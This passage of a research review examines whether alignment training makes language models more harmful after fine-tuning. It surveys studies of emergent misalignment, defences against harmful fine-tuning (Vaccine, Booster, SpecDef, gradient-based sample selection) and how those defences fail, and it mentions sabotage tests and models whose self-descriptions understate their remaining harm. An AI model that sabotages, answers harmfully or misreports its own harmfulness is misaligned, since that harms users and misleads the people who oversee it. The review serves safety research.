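The experiments confirm only part of the theory. The researchers found that a few directions dominate F, as the first condition requires, but computing the bend in a real model required too much computation. They did measure how much the total weight change from fine-tuning overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally larger for bad advice and openly harmful data than for harmless data. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and needs less computation, the overlap did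 not clearly predict harm. Even with full fine-tuning, the overlap couldn't show whether the weights had followed a curve, because it depended only on where they ended up.

The argument also applies to any skill that depends on a few sensitive directions. It can explain why A₁ rises above A₀, but not why A₁ would exceed the level of a never-aligned model.

### Does more safety training make the fall worse?

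*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that curvature changes during training. Additional safety training made a model about 100 times less sensitive along its most safety-relevant directions in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the sensitivity of part of the last layer 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This complicates the idea that alignment lies in sharply curved directions from the start.

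However, the measurements may partly reflect how well the model had learned to refuse. They use the gradients on refusal examples, which shrink as the model assigns those refusals a higher probability and grow again when it stops refusing. The sharper curvature could therefore be a result of lost safety rather than its cause. After the harmless fine-tuning, just 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%, which fits the earlier evidence that alignment training leaves a trace.

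The same study tests more directly whether extra alignment makes a model worse after perturbation. Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B additional safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which lowered their rates of unsafe answers from 6% and 7% to zero. They then fine-tuned all versions in the same way on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer afterwards.

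| Model and fine-tuning | No extra safety training | 256 examples | About 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca, all weights | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly, all weights | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca, all weights | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly, all weights | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama, Alpaca, LoRA | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, Alpaca, LoRA | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

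When the fine-tuning changed all the weights, the models with 256 extra safety examples ended up worse than those with none in all four comparisons. With about 10,000 examples, they ended up better in three of the four. With LoRA, both amounts of extra safety training led to a much higher rate of unsafe answers in Llama, but the reverse in Qwen.

This resembles matched overshoot more closely than most of the evidence so far, but the baseline is an ordinary aligned model, not a never-aligned one. Each result averages only two training runs, and in Fraser and colleagues' experiments the random seed alone could change a model's compliance rate by nine points. That could account for some of the smaller gaps, though probably not for Llama's with LoRA. No control gave the models 256 harmless examples in place of the safety ones, so the extra harm could come from the additional round of fine-tuning,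 regardless of what the examples taught.

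## Which kinds of alignment training hold up better under perturbation?

Some kinds of extra alignment training make a model hold up better after a perturbation, so overshoot can't be a general consequence of alignment. However, almost none of these experiments included a never-aligned model. Most compared aligned models with and without some added training or defence.

### Rewarding beneficial behaviour

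In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach an OpenAI model fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They generated conversations that called for judgement rather than a blanket refusal, across twelve fields including health and law. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was a standard reinforcement learning mix.

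The comparison model, a *compute-matched baseline*, started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mix. Any difference between the models therefore can't come from longer training. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Training on the same added conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead produced no significant gain on ten representative tests, so the reward mattered more than the conversations.

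Each conversation began with a description of a character for the model to play, which tested whether the gains would last under pressure. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health tests, where higher is better.

| Character | Compute-matched baseline | Trait-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
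| Gives disallowed mental health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |

The trait-trained model kept its whole gain when asked to play harmful characters, and its lead over the other model grew to three or four times its original size. Both models improved by similar amounts when asked to play a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model had not just become worse at playing characters.

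The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. This time they compared the trait-trained model with a model from before the reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall in score, model before reinforcement learning | Fall in score, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
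| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at medicine, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained one. It also scored higher on alignment after the fine-tuning, so a lower starting score doesn't explain its smaller drop.

The change of baseline weakens this second result. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make good behaviour harder to dislodge. The earlier model also can't clearly be called never-aligned, since it behaved well enough for its score on the alignment questions to fall by 0.46 points.

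More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement in the main tests. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the alignment test questions, compared with 13.2% for the compute-matched baseline. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that both models answered were counted.

Other ways of teaching good character have been less durable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites work in which later capability training eroded some effects of alignment training done before the usual post-training, and other work in which a small share of conflicting examples erased them. Pre-training on accounts of well-behaved AI also did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, although ordinary safety training did protect some larger chat models during reinforcement learning.

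### Safety training for agents

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to act for its user, can do harm even when the request is innocent. Asked to free up space on a full disk, it might delete important files. ToolEmu is a set of 144 tasks for agents with simulated tools, many of which involve this kind of risk. An automatic judge scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

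In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Benjamin Plaut set out to test whether helpfulness training would erode the safety of four openly available models. All four scored badly on safety from the start, even though their developers had trained them for safety. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out what the user needed.

Plaut therefore used preference training to make the models safer, then gave them a second round of preference training for helpfulness alone. For comparison, other copies received only the helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that survived is

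persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness only)

If a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, its persistence is (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. The four models tested also averaged 84% at both training strengths, with individual averages ranging from 64% to slightly over 100%. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of its gain survived the later safety training.

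This is close to a test for matched overshoot, because models with and without the added safety training went through the same helpfulness training. The models with the added safety training ended up safer. The other models don't count as never-aligned, since their developers had given them some safety training, but that training had evidently done little for this kind of safety.

The perturbation was also fairly mild. It used no deliberately harmful data, and the training method penalised large departures from the safety-trained model. Plaut points out that the same kind of penalty had not prevented large changes in the first round, but can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

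Across all the training combinations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit). Training on both goals at once followed the same trend, though there were fewer suitable examples for it. Yet an agent can do well on both by gathering information before it acts. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training examples, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one of the judges. Some of the safety that lasted in the smaller models may therefore be a general reluctance to act.

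### Preparing a model for later changes

Developers can defend a model against harmful fine-tuning during alignment, during the fine-tuning or afterwards. *Antibody* (2026) notes that a defence added during alignment only has to be applied once but can't adapt to the data used in later fine-tuning.

Two defences of this kind, Vaccine and Booster, disturb the model while it is learning to be safe. Vaccine disturbs the activations:

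h̃ = h + ρ · g / ‖g‖

Here h is the activations at one layer, g is the direction of change in h that raises the safety-training loss fastest, and ρ is how far h is pushed in that direction. The model has to learn to answer safely despite the push, which should help if later fine-tuning shifts its activations in a similar way.

Booster simulates a small harmful update to the weights at each training step, then undoes it. The training gradient becomes

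g_safe + λ (g_harm − g̃_harm)

where g_harm is the gradient on harmful examples before the simulated update, g̃_harm is the gradient after it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The extra term favours weights from which a harmful update makes little progress. If one update would cut the loss on harmful examples from 4 to 3 in one version of a model and from 4 to 3.9 in another, Booster's training should move toward the second.

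In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) aligned Llama-2-7B with each of the two defences and with both together, then fine-tuned all three versions on harmful examples. The last column gives the score from OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer.

| Defence | Refusals before harmful fine-tuning | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
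| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The combined defence produced the safest text but the fewest refusals. This may be chance, since there were only ten test prompts and one run per version. When Akram and colleagues repeated the combined defence, it kept 40% of its refusals instead of 20%. They didn't test an undefended model or a never-aligned one, so the experiment can't show whether any of the defences helped.

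In a broader test, Hossain and colleagues found that current defences of this type largely failed on their tampering benchmark. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Vaccine and Booster both need careful tuning, and that poor settings can make the defence fail or the training unstable.

### Choosing the fine-tuning examples

A company that wants to fine-tune a model without losing its safety can also leave out the examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Thong Bach and colleagues chose examples by the size of their gradients, which shows how strongly training on each one would change the model's weights. Examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, very different from a chat model's usual wordy replies. The method removes examples with unusually high or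 low loss, then skips those with large gradients by training on the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient size.

They fine-tuned three aligned models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
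|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection is the important control, because training on fewer examples may do less damage regardless of which examples are chosen. Selection by gradient kept models much safer than random selection did, while average performance on the new tasks stayed about the same or improved. Capping the size of the gradients barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate was still 31.2%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made models even safer, but they learned the new tasks slightly less well.

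All the models in the safety comparison started out aligned, but Bach and colleagues also measured how far some fine-tuned models' output probabilities were from those of the pre-trained and aligned versions. Training on large-gradient examples left Qwen2.5-7B closer to its pre-trained version (0.14) than to its aligned one (0.25). With moderate gradients, the distances were almost equal (0.18 and 0.17). These results support the idea of a pull toward pre-training, but without a harm rate for the pre-trained model, they can't show whether the fine-tuned model became more harmful than the pre-trained one.

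### Slowing harmful learning

Developers can also make a model slower to retrain, without changing its answers, by increasing the curvature of its loss. Where the curvature is high, training becomes unstable unless the steps are small. In the simplest theory, a safe step size is 1/L, where L is a bound on the curvature. Raising L a hundredfold makes each safe step a hundred times smaller, so training needs many more steps.

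SpecDef, the method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), raises the curvature by enlarging parts of selected weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the output. It uses the same trick as the hair-trigger models, but to slow learning instead of speeding it up.

SpecDef provably slows standard training. But for a broad class of such methods, someone who knows enough about the defence can provably restore fast learning with only a linear increase in the size of the model. This kind of defence may therefore prevent accidental damage, but it isn't reliable against a determined attacker. SpecDef also slows learning in general, so it would hinder useful fine-tuning and later safety repairs.

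Earlier defences had done little to slow the learning of harmful knowledge. Rosati and colleagues tested nine of them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The defended models initially scored between 20% and 34% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, but in one typical training set-up, all nine rose above 60% in fewer than a hundred steps. These tests compare defended versions of an aligned model with one another, not with a never-aligned model. Slower learning is also weak evidence about overshoot, because it changes how long a model takes to become harmful, not how harmful it can eventually become.

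### A model's picture of itself

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a defence aimed at the model's character. They showed a model two summaries of a news article, one written by the model and one by an older Claude model, and trained it to pick out its own. This training does not address harm. They applied it to GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, either before or after training that causes emergent misalignment.

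The bad training usually confused the models about themselves. When asked who they were, many gave varied and often false answers, and in nearly every case their ability to recognise their own writing fell to about chance level.

Self-recognition training repaired misalignment in GPT-4.1 about as well as three other kinds of training did. Training on unpopular artistic tastes had raised the model's average misalignment score, which combines false beliefs, malicious answers and two tests of willingness to sabotage, from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four.

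It was more useful as prevention. When given to GPT-4.1 before the bad training, it was the only one of the four that improved every part of the measure. It was also the most consistent across the three models, though not always the best. By contrast, correct financial or medical advice works well as a repair, but when Qwen was trained on it first, later training on risky financial advice made the model more misaligned than if it had received no preparation. That resembles matched overshoot, but the comparison model was an ordinary aligned Qwen.

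The researchers repeated the summary task with random labels to test whether a confused identity helps cause misalignment. Training on these labels increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the bad training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the corresponding GPT-4.1 models, so they have no scores. However, random labels might do damage on any subject, and the comparison tasks can't rule this out because they all had correct answers.

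Another experiment bears on whether alignment creates its own weakness. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model who it is. Removing that prompt during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment on all three datasets tested, and by more than half for risky financial advice. Tagade and colleagues conclude that giving a model a clear assistant character also gives harmful fine-tuning a target. But base models can develop emergent misalignment without such a character, and removing a prompt isn't the same as removing alignment training. The study compares only aligned models, with and without these interventions. Including a never-aligned model would have tested the claim more directly.

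### Harm that remains after repair

Formerly aligned models can often recover quickly, but they don't always recover fully. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair each model with correct answers or secure code. A judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the worst of ten answers to each question. The last column, calculated here from their averages, shows how much of the increase in harmfulness remained after repair.

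| Model and training | Original | After bad training | After repair | Increase remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, trivia | 1.29 | 4.20 | 1.72 | 15% |
| Mini, trivia | 1.32 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 86% |
| Nano, trivia | 1.27 | 3.93 | 3.38 | 79% |
| Full size, code | 1.29 | 2.66 | 1.69 | 29% |
| Mini, code | 1.32 | 3.23 | 2.28 | 50% |
| Nano, code | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 116% |

The full-size models recovered most of their original behaviour, but the smaller ones trained on trivia kept most of the added harm. The nano model trained on code scored slightly higher for harm after repair than before, but the rise could be chance (p = 0.31). The experiment therefore shows that the repair failed, but not that it made the model worse.

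The models' self-descriptions improved more than their answers did. After repair, on a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models averaged 0.14 for self-described harmfulness but 0.43 for the harmfulness of their answers. A developer who relied on these self-descriptions could miss much of the remaining harm.

The "original" models here are ordinary aligned GPT-4.1 models, so the remaining harm isn't necessarily overshoot. A never-aligned GPT-4.1 might score higher or lower than the repaired models. The harm came from the bad training and an incomplete repair, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the original alignment training made it worse.
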